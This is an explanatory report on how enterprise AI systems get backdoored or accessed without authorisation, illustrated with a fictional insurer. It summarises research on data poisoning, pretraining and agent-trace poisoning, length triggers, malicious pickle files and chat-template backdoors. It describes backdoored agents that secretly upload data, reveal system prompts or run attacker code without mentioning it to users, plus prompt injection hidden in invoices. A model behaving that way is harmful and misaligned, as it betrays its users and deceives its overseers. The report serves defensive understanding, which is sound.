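# Backdoors and unauthorised access in enterprise AI systems: how they happen and what they would do to the services that depend on them

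## What is an enterprise AI system made of, and where can someone tamper with it?

An enterprise AI system is a language model together with the data, software, accounts and machines that an organisation connects to it for its staff to use. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next small piece. Microsoft describes a model as a combination of weights (large tables of numbers adjusted during training) and the code that turns those numbers into answers. Early office uses mostly produced only text, such as summaries and drafts. Many current systems are agents, in which the model acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, warn that an agent may open files, fetch passwords or carry out financial operations before a human reviewer can intervene.

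The behaviour of enterprise AI systems comes from data as well as code, so an attacker has more places to tamper with them. According to Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a guide to the parts of AI development, an attack on a model's weights can do as much damage as an attack on the code of a conventional program. The best-known form of tampering is the backdoor, a hidden change that makes a system behave normally until a chosen condition, called the trigger, occurs, and then do what the attacker wants. For example, a model that assesses insurance claims might score them fairly unless the notes contain a certain phrase, in which case it recommends payment. A date or the length of the input can also serve as a trigger.

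### From base model to checkpoint

Calder Mutual, a fictional insurer, wants an internal assistant that can look up policy rules, summarise claims, draft letters and update claim records. Training a model from scratch would cost far too much, so its engineers start from a base model, a general-purpose model that another organisation has trained. They pick one with open weights, which anyone can download from a public model hub. They could instead have paid for access to a model that an outside company runs on its own machines, as Google notes many firms do. Calder Mutual would have had fewer files to guard that way, but its engineers could not have inspected the model's weights.

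Most of the people who can change the base model work outside the company that uses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, notes that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building. The developer controls the weights, and the hub controls the copy that customers download. People who write web pages also have some influence, because developers gather training text from the web. In one experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. A flaw introduced here can reach every product built on the model. It would reach Calder Mutual through a supply chain attack, which compromises something the victim trusts and installs. For example, an attacker might upload a doctored copy of a well-known model under a nearly identical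 name and wait for the insurer's engineers to download it.

Besides the weights, the download usually includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and scripts that load the model into memory. Engineers may also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model for a task. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists all of these as places to tamper, and points out that a malicious adapter can alter a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. An engineer who checked only the base weights would miss the adapter.

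Next comes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Calder Mutual uses several thousand past claims, each with an experienced claims handler's decision. Claims staff, outside contractors who label the examples and the engineers who assemble the files can all alter this material. Any of them could carry out data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wishes. For example, a contractor could add invented claims from one repair garage, all labelled "valid", so that the assistant learns to favour that garage. The damage stays inside the company but affects everyone who uses the assistant.

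People other than engineers can also have access to training data. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) separates the people who curate example answers from those who rank a model's answers so that later training can steer it towards the preferred ones. Each group can corrupt a different set of data. Its lifecycle model also includes a loop from use back to training. If Calder Mutual trains the next version of its assistant on employees' ratings and corrections, any employee with access to the assistant can influence that version a little.

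Fine-tuning produces a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights. Machine-learning engineers, storage administrators and the automated pipeline that tests new versions and puts them into service can all replace this file. Batzolis and colleagues describe how an intruder who controls the pipeline could introduce a poisoned model, falsify the records to show that it passed its tests, and suppress the alerts that would warn defenders. Engineers also often quantise a model before use, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it costs less to run. A model that looks harmless at full precision can behave differently once quantised, and tests on the original file would then miss the change in the version that employees use.

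### From checkpoint to daily use

Calder Mutual's product team tells the model what to do through a system prompt, which is separate from the checkpoint and contains the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user speaks to it. These might limit the assistant to company policy and forbid it to disclose one customer's details to another. The prompt is ordinary text in a database or configuration file, so anyone who can edit it can change how the assistant behaves in every conversation from the next request onwards, without any training. Security researchers who broke into Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that they could have rewritten its prompts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations also share and reuse prompt templates. This gives outsiders another way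 to alter a prompt.

The assistant gets its knowledge of current policy from a retrieval store, the set of indexed documents that an AI system fetches passages from to answer a question. The company can update these documents without retraining the assistant, but a very large number of people can influence its answers through them. Any employee who can save a file to an indexed folder can add a false rule, and customers and suppliers add text whenever the company indexes their letters and invoices.

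In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its operator or user had given them. For example, a claimant might add a line to a repair invoice telling the assistant to approve the claim, and the assistant might do so while summarising the invoice. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

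What an injected instruction can achieve depends on the assistant's tools and credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. Calder Mutual's assistant holds one for the claims database and another for email. IT administrators decide how much each credential permits, and the developers of third-party connectors can change what the tools do. Narrow permissions help, but Batzolis and colleagues caution that an attacker can chain individually permitted actions into an unauthorised one. For example, an attacker could use the assistant's permissions to read customer files and send email to get a customer's file out of the company.

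A gateway sits between the employees and the model. This program routes each request to the right model and often holds the keys for several outside providers. Calder Mutual's platform engineers configure it, but if they built it on a public software library, that library's maintainers can change it too. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) explains that a compromise of a widely used gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request. A configuration file left readable from the web can also reveal the company's keys to anyone who finds it.

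Finally, the model runs on machines, with server software that passes it requests. The administrators who control both may work for Calder Mutual, a cloud company or an inference provider, which is a firm that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. If a server doesn't require a login, a stranger may be able to use expensive computing power, copy the model or poison it.

Google's *Risks* page divides responsibility between a "Model Creator", who trains or develops models, and a "Model Consumer", who builds products with them. Calder Mutual is a consumer of the base model and becomes a creator once it fine-tunes that model, so it takes on a creator's duties while knowing little about the original training.

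### Four problems that share one name

People say "backdoor" of at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Malicious code in the software around a model is ordinary malware. It may be in a package that the assistant depends on, or in the model file, where it runs as soon as someone loads the model. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries, covers this risk alongside poisoned data and models. Code review and malware scanners are the natural defence, but they are imperfect. The guidance cites research from 2025 in which infected model files passed the security checks of popular sharing platforms.

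Altering instructions or documents leaves the code and the weights intact. If someone rewrites Calder Mutual's system prompt or plants a false policy in its retrieval store, the model still works as its makers intended, but from bad text. Engineers often verify a checkpoint by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a matching hash is no evidence about the retrieval store, the tool descriptions or the configuration.

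An intruder can use stolen or forgotten access to get into an AI system without changing it. A former contractor's key may still work, or an employee may type a password into a fake login page. Batzolis and colleagues add that access keys can remain valid after a company retires a model, which is easy to overlook. Getting in by any of these routes is unauthorised access, though the intruder may then plant something more lasting.

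Learned behaviour is unique to machine learning. If a programmer made conventional claims software favour one garage, the program would contain an instruction to that effect, and a patient reviewer could read it. A backdoored model contains no such line. Training has adjusted a great many numbers, and those that carry the hidden rule may also help the model with grammar or with the real policy rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis* states that a defender with access to all the weights may still have no clean copy for comparison, and that there is no mature method for working out what behaviour a suspicious pattern of numbers produces. Testing can also miss a backdoor, because attackers choose triggers that rarely occur in normal use.

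A backdoor is not necessarily spread evenly through a model's weights. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a backdoor in a model with 8 billion weights, in which a three-word Latin phrase switched the output from English to French. Components in the early layers combined the phrase's words into a signal at one position in the text, the middle layers carried that signal in a form unlike the model's normal representation of language, and the final layer converted it into French. Disrupting that position disabled the trigger but also harmed the model's ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) offers a partial explanation, since some of the components that responded to such triggers also set the output language in normal text. The overlap between the two sets of components was 0.18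 to 0.43, where 1 means the sets are identical.

A backdoor can be detected even when there is no readable code to inspect. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), AI auditors and a purpose-built detector could both identify one kind of weight edit in a collection of 217 checkpoints without a clean copy for comparison. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) considers his own scanner useful for deciding which models need a closer look, but not for certifying that a model is clean.

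### What a restart or retraining removes

Restarting a system reloads its stored files, so it clears only tampering confined to the running machine's memory. Retraining is harder to assess, partly because the word covers both further training of the same weights and starting again from a different base model. Experiments suggest further training weakens a learned backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three coding models. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which a model does what the attacker intended, began at 100%. Fine-tuning on clean data cut it to between 7% and 20%, and a further stage of training by trial and reward left it almost unchanged. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the attack success rate was about 40% after fine-tuning on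 an unrelated task, while the model's accuracy on that task was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's.

An attacker who expects retraining can design a backdoor to survive it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect after several rounds of fine-tuning, while those designed to last kept more than 99%. These are laboratory results on fairly small open models, and the rates might differ elsewhere. Retraining changes only the model's weights, so tampering with any other part of the system survives it.

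| Part | Kind of tampering | Survives a restart? | Survives retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Backdoor from poisoned data or edited weights | Yes | Often in part; a clean replacement model removes it |
| Tokenizer, adapter and loading scripts | Malicious code or altered behaviour | Yes | Yes, if engineers reuse the same files |
| Fine-tuning data | Data poisoning | Yes | Yes, if the next round uses the same data; otherwise often in part |
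| Checkpoint | Swapped file or edited weights | Yes | Often in part; no, if training restarts from a clean earlier copy |
| System prompt | Rewritten instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval store | False documents or prompt injection | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and credentials | Malicious connector or stolen key | Yes, until someone removes the connector or cancels the key | Yes |
| Gateway | Malicious code or exposed keys | Yes | Yes |
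| Machines: installed software | Malicious code | Yes | Yes |
| Machines: running memory | Temporary change to the loaded model | No | No, once the new weights are loaded |

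## How does poisoned training data put a backdoor into a model?

Training treats planted examples the same way as legitimate ones. The training software gives the model an example, compares its answer with the one in the dataset, and computes a number called the loss, which is high when the two are far apart. It then adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Anyone who can add examples to the dataset can therefore control part of what the model learns without editing its code or weights directly.

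To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. *MetaBackdoor* sets out the usual recipe: take some ordinary examples, put the trigger into each input, and replace the correct answer with a target answer. The developer mixes these with the clean data and trains on everything. If α is the share of poisoned examples in the mixture, the average loss is

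L(θ) = (1 − α) · L_clean(θ) + α · L_triggered(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. L_clean is the average loss on the clean examples, measured against the correct answers. L_triggered is the average loss on the poisoned examples, measured against the attacker's target. The training software searches for weights that make the sum small.

A small α can still do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, fine-tunes its claims assistant on 3,900 real claims and 100 made up by a contractor, so α is 2.5%. Each made-up claim looks plainly suspect, contains a certain phrase and is labelled "valid". Cross-entropy, a standard measure of loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the dataset's answer. If the model at first gives "valid" a probability of 1% on the made-up claims, its loss on each is about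 4.6. If its average loss on the real claims is 0.2, the first term is 0.195 and the second is 0.115. The made-up claims are 2.5% of the data but 37% of the loss, so they have a large effect on how training changes the weights.

The model could lower that loss by approving every claim, but it would then get many real claims wrong and the first term would rise. If it approves suspect claims only when the phrase is present, the second term falls almost to zero and the first stays where it was. The clean examples also help the attacker, because they train the model to behave normally whenever the phrase is absent.

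The attack weakens when the training data also include clean examples that happen to meet the trigger condition but carry correct answers. *MetaBackdoor* reports that the attack success rate of its narrowest trigger was 97% with 20 such examples and 78% with 100. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a trigger that clean data rarely contain.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers usually check a model by its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. If a share q of those test inputs contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

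(1 − q) × accuracy on normal inputs + q × accuracy on triggered inputs

Calder Mutual would draw its test claims from its own files, where the contractor's phrase probably never appears. If so, q is zero, and the model's behaviour on triggered claims doesn't affect the score. Even if one test claim in 1,000 contained the phrase and the model got every such claim wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. An engineer could easily attribute that drop to chance.

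*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that poisoned training data can put a backdoor into an image classifier, and it gave the field its basic idea of a backdoor. The paper considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and then tests the result on private images. The customer specifies the network's structure, so a dishonest trainer cannot add a second network that detects the trigger and combine its output with the classifier's. Gu and colleagues asked whether poisoned data could instead set the original network's weights so that it both classified images and detected the trigger.

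In one set of experiments, the network read handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner of the image. The team trained 90 versions, each of which misread one particular digit as another when the pixel was present. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and every version produced the attacker's digit on at least 99.91% of triggered images. In a variant that shifted every digit up by one, some of the filters in the network's first layer had become trigger detectors. Poisoned images equal to about 10% of the dataset were enough to create the backdoor.

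The better-known experiment used American street signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. Three backdoored networks each misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. The researchers also put a sticky note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

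They then retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting a downloaded model. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of stickered ones. Retraining had weakened the backdoor but not removed it, because the layers that detected the sticker had not changed.

### The 250-document experiment

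Language models start with pretraining, a long stage in which they learn to predict text gathered mostly from the web. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. If a model is trained on 260 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

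Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of the amount of clean data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

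The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in a prompt. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors become measurable only after further training. They measured it by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

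The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The same 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into both the model with 600 million parameters and the one with 13 billion, even though they made up a much smaller share of the larger model's training data. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's 260 billion, or about one token in 620,000. If the effect depended on the share of poisoned data, an attacker would have needed around 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the larger model.

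This is surprising from the training objective alone, where α multiplies the poisoned term. One plausible explanation is that training on clean text without the trigger does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into the same weight update, which suggests that the number of separate updates matters.

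The pattern held for other behaviours. The team took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

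They also tested fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave the same result. The backdoored Llama models mostly kept refusing when the trigger was missing or when the prompt contained something similar to it. For a company like Calder Mutual, adding more honest claims to a dataset is therefore a poor defence against a contractor who has already added enough poisoned ones.

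### What 250 documents might not do

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. The results don't suggest that larger models would need more poisoned documents, but they don't rule it out. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and users would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

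A follow-up a year later, by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, addressed both questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training and turned it into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, which the attacker could change at any time without modifying the model again.

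The backdoor survived post-training. In the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The rate was lower in the smaller models, at 51.9% and 13.1%, so in this range larger models were more vulnerable. On ordinary benchmarks the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), and without the trigger they almost never produced the malicious command. Tests before post-training would have found little even with the trigger, because the model had not yet learned to act as an agent.

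Hu and colleagues measured these success rates by giving the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counting a success if any attempt produced the command. They reasoned that an agent in use meets the same trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, but if every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of 92.7% on this measure would mean that only about 8% of individual attempts succeeded on average.

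The type of trigger also mattered a great deal. The high figures come from a trigger made of ordinary text that would naturally appear on the intended victim's computers, so the attacker would not have to insert anything later. The largest model's rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which someone would have to plant where the agent would read it. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as if describing how some software behaves, usually worked much better than imitation conversations. They are also harder to filter out because they have no telltale format.

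This study also does not show that 250 documents could do the same damage. The 92.7% result came from poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the earlier experiment. Researchers also tested a 0.0005% share, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in 250 documents. At that level, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

### Poisoned records of an agent at work

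To train an agent for a particular job, developers often fine-tune it on interaction traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and what it did next. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a powerful "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on the records.

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, mainly at the business software company ServiceNow, used two benchmarks to test three ways of exploiting this process. One benchmark put the agent in the role of a customer service worker with access to a retailer's or airline's tools, and the other had it carry out tasks on websites. In each case the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared.

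The simplest method was to put poisoned traces directly into the fine-tuning data. In the retail test the team added them to 4,000 clean examples and trained Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At 7 billion parameters, the results changed abruptly:

| Poisoned traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 97.1% |

The website agent needed more poisoned traces. About 225 were the fewest that had any effect, while 454, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 99.1%. These results support the idea that a small number of examples can be enough, but they also show that the number depends on the task and the trigger. In one comparison on the website benchmark with 5% of the data poisoned, a natural-language trigger worked 98.2% of the time and a random-looking one only 8.4%. Larger models were no safer, as 200 poisoned traces gave a success rate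 of 47% on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

In another test, the developer's only mistake was downloading a backdoored base model. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% in the customer service test and at 100% on websites. By contrast, the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues studied lost most of their backdoors when fine-tuned on clean data. One likely reason for the difference is that Boisvert and colleagues had used heavily poisoned data to plant their backdoors, with 50% of it poisoned in one case and 25% in the other.

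Zhan and colleagues identify two factors that may help a backdoor survive clean fine-tuning: its initial strength and its compatibility with the weight changes that clean training makes. By using both to strengthen a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter coding model before release, they raised the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. A further stage of training by trial and reward did not remove the backdoor. Anthropic's earlier work on "sleeper agents" had also found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents a scanner for such models.

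The most unusual of the three methods in *Malice in Agentland* requires no access to the dataset. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output and waits for the teacher model to encounter them. If the teacher follows them, its traces record the mistake, and the student model trained on those traces learns to repeat it. A prompt injection normally affects one session, but here it lastingly changes another model's behaviour. On the website benchmark, the traces also went through two automatic checks, in which other models labelled each trace with a goal and scored its quality. The poisoned traces that passed made up 2.3% of the data.

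After training on these records, the student agents carried out the attack 100% of the time in the customer service test and 91.7% of the time on websites. Training made them far more likely to follow the injected instruction that served as the trigger, which had worked only 17% and 41% of the time, respectively, before fine-tuning. This baseline is needed because, as the researchers acknowledge, the agents might have been vulnerable to prompt injection from the start.

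A developer would probably have been pleased with these agents. Because most of the training data was good, the share of tasks they completed in the customer service test rose from 23% to 44%. Screening the data helped only a little. The best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned website traces, but the roughly 370 it missed were still more than the 225 at which direct poisoning had begun to work.

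A model can learn to hide a backdoor from the same training examples that install it. In *SilentCall* (2026), each poisoned example is a normal conversation with one added tool call that uploads data. The rest is unchanged, including the agent's reply to the user, so the reply never mentions the upload. Models trained on these examples learned to make the call without mentioning it, although no part of the training explicitly rewarded silence. A company that judged its agent only by its replies would not notice the uploads.

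### Coding agents

Agents that write software are an attractive target, since they already have permission to run commands on a programmer's machine. In Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, describe how an attacker can turn such an agent against its user. Their concern is with post-training. A developer who fine-tunes on a poisoned dataset, or who starts from a checkpoint that someone else has poisoned, may end up with an agent that runs the attacker's code. Anyone who downloads the poisoned checkpoint inherits the backdoor without ever handling the data that created it. (An attacker can also alter a finished checkpoint directly, with no training data involved.)

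*Kerkoporta* (2026) gives an idea of what such an attack requires. The researchers started with about 2,400 programming tasks that a stronger model had solved correctly. Correct solutions, like clean examples in the training objective, help an attacker by keeping the agent good at its job. The researchers used these tasks to plant backdoors in models with 4 and 9 billion parameters by training a small adapter, a stage that ran on a single graphics processor. They tested the method in three programs that let a model work as a coding agent: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. They also compared each model with a clean counterpart on two standard sets of programming tasks to judge how well the backdoor stayed hidden.

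### A trigger with nothing to see

In all these cases the trigger is something in the text, so a careful person might spot it. *MetaBackdoor*, by researchers from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, uses the length of the input instead. A language model needs word order to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so it receives information about each token's position. That information also reveals how long the input is, and training can teach the model a hidden rule that depends on that length.

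The basic experiment used four open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Olmo 3. The models sorted news articles by topic, and the backdoor made them choose one fixed topic when the input met a length condition. The condition was a minimum length, a range of lengths or a single exact length. The attack success rate was above 96% in every case and reached 100% for Qwen and Phi. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91.4%, and it approached 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned.

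In the news task, accuracy hardly changed on inputs that did not meet the length condition. Gemma scored 91.0% with an exact-length backdoor and 91.7% without it. On a harder test of general knowledge, accuracy on such inputs fell by about 5.6 percentage points, which a careful developer might notice. Long inputs are common, unlike strange phrases, so a test set with many long documents could also expose the backdoor. The researchers suggest asking similar questions at different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour.

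To check that the model was responding to length, the team gave it short articles but altered the position information so that the words appeared further apart. Before this change, the model assigned 24% of the articles to the attacker's topic, about what one would expect by chance. Doubling the distances raised the share to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding blank padding that the model ignores had no effect.

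The researchers then planted more harmful behaviours. One backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt once the input passed 64 tokens. By 67 tokens it did so every time, even for prompts it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general rule to copy out whatever instructions it held. Another made the model try to email the conversation to an outsider once it grew long enough. It did this in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens. In the 32 trials that ran past 700 tokens, it produced an email request with the right contents 75% of the time. No user had to type anything unusual. The researchers call this a proof of concept because a real system might block the email or ask a person to confirm it.

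The success rate of about 40% after unrelated fine-tuning is for the backdoor that reveals system prompts. The team planted it with a dataset of programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. An attacker would lose more than half the successes, but the developer would have no obvious reason to suspect anything, because the model sorted news almost exactly as well as a clean one. The 90 poisoned examples were used for the simpler news backdoor, so the two results do not show that 90 examples can create a backdoor that survives retraining.

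### Who could supply the poison?

All of these researchers put the poison in the data themselves or simulated a setting in which it would arrive. A real attacker would first have to get the poison into the data, and how hard that is depends on where the data come from.

Web text is open to the most people, because anyone can publish a page and many sites let visitors edit one. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is far more than 250 documents, but the developer might filter the text out or never collect it. The attacker also has little control over which companies eventually use the model. This route suits someone who wants to affect many organisations at once, or who can choose a trigger that only the intended victim would produce. Calder Mutual could do very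 little about it, because it never sees the pretraining data.

Contractors can target a model more precisely. A person who labels claims for Calder Mutual knows which company will use the data, roughly what the model will do and what format the examples take. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which tools the agent can use, and a contractor might well learn this from the work. One labeller could also add enough bad examples, since a hundred among several thousand could take a few days. Companies that use public datasets face a similar risk from strangers. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. However, Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the practicalities of infiltrating contractors much less than those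 of altering web pages.

A firm's own logs can carry poisoned data even though only its staff and systems write them, because an agent's logs include whatever the agent read. If Calder Mutual trained its next assistant on records of the current one at work, a claimant who hid instructions in a repair invoice could influence the new model without access to any training file. The current assistant would have to obey the instructions, and enough of those records would have to reach the training set. Going by the thresholds in *Malice in Agentland*, one invoice would almost certainly be too few, but a fraud ring that submits hundreds of claims could plausibly succeed. The company has an advantage it lacks with web text, because it decides which records to train on and can trace each one to the customer, document and tool that produced it.

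## How can a finished model be tampered with before or while it runs?

An attacker with no access to a model's training data can still tamper with the finished model. Opportunities arise when engineers open a downloaded model's files, run the small programs that come with it, adapt it to their own work and install it on a machine. A check that works at one of these steps may offer no protection at the next.

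### Files that run code when opened

To save a model, software turns the objects in a computer's memory into a file, a process called serialisation. The programming language Python has a built-in serialisation format called pickle, which the popular machine-learning library PyTorch long used by default. A pickle file contains instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the objects when it loads the file, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. If an engineer at Calder Mutual loaded a malicious pickle file, the attacker's program would run with the engineer's permissions before anyone used the model.

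In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. Loading either one gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle files, but its scanner missed these. The uploader had packed them in an unusual compression format and left them broken partway through. The scanner treated a broken file as an error, but Python follows the instructions in order, so it runs the malicious ones before it reaches the broken part. ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI". Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the firm's warning and improved its scanner. The firm thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active attack.

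Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, has no place for such instructions. The file starts with a list of the model's weight tables, giving the size, number type and position of each, and the rest is numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the format in 2023 and found no serious flaw that would let a file run code.

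However, safetensors protects only the way a model's weights are stored. A safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights, and converting a suspicious pickle file to safetensors preserves any backdoor in its weights. The format also doesn't cover the scripts, templates and settings that come in the same download.

Many older models exist only as pickle files. Since early 2025, PyTorch has by default rebuilt only a short list of harmless object types from these files, but researchers found that a crafted file could get around the same restriction in earlier versions. A more cautious engineer would open an unfamiliar file on a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, credentials or company data, save the weights as safetensors and then delete the machine. This confines any malicious code that runs when the file opens, but it does not show how the model will behave later.

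### Chat templates

A language model receives its whole input as one stream of text. The chat template, a short program that the server software runs on every request, marks which parts come from the operator, the user and the model. GGUF, a widely used format for quantised models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. The original developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the smaller GGUF files that many companies use.

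Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that one of these volunteers could plant a backdoor without changing a single weight. The team, from the security firm Pillar Security and Fujitsu, added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. If m is the conversation, T(m) is the text the original template produces, τ is the trigger and π is a hidden instruction, the altered template T′ works like this:

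T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

An instruction hidden from the user goes in front of the operator's system prompt, where models are trained to give instructions the most authority.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on four programs for running them. With the trigger present, a backdoor designed to produce plausible errors cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. Another made the models include web addresses chosen by the attacker, with success rates above 80%. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 trials on two agent benchmarks, where the backdoor took control of the agents' tools and got past every prompt-injection defence the benchmarks offered. Those defences inspect content arriving from users or documents, but the template adds its instruction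 separately. In tests on two real agent programs, BrowserUse and OpenHands, the attack led to stolen credentials and to malicious code in software the agents produced.

Hugging Face's automated scans missed the altered files. Scanners look mainly for files that could run dangerous code, and in 2024 researchers had found a flaw that could allow this in a program that processes templates. Running templates in a sandbox, which restricts what they can do, fixes that flaw but doesn't stop this attack, which only needs the template to add text to the prompt.

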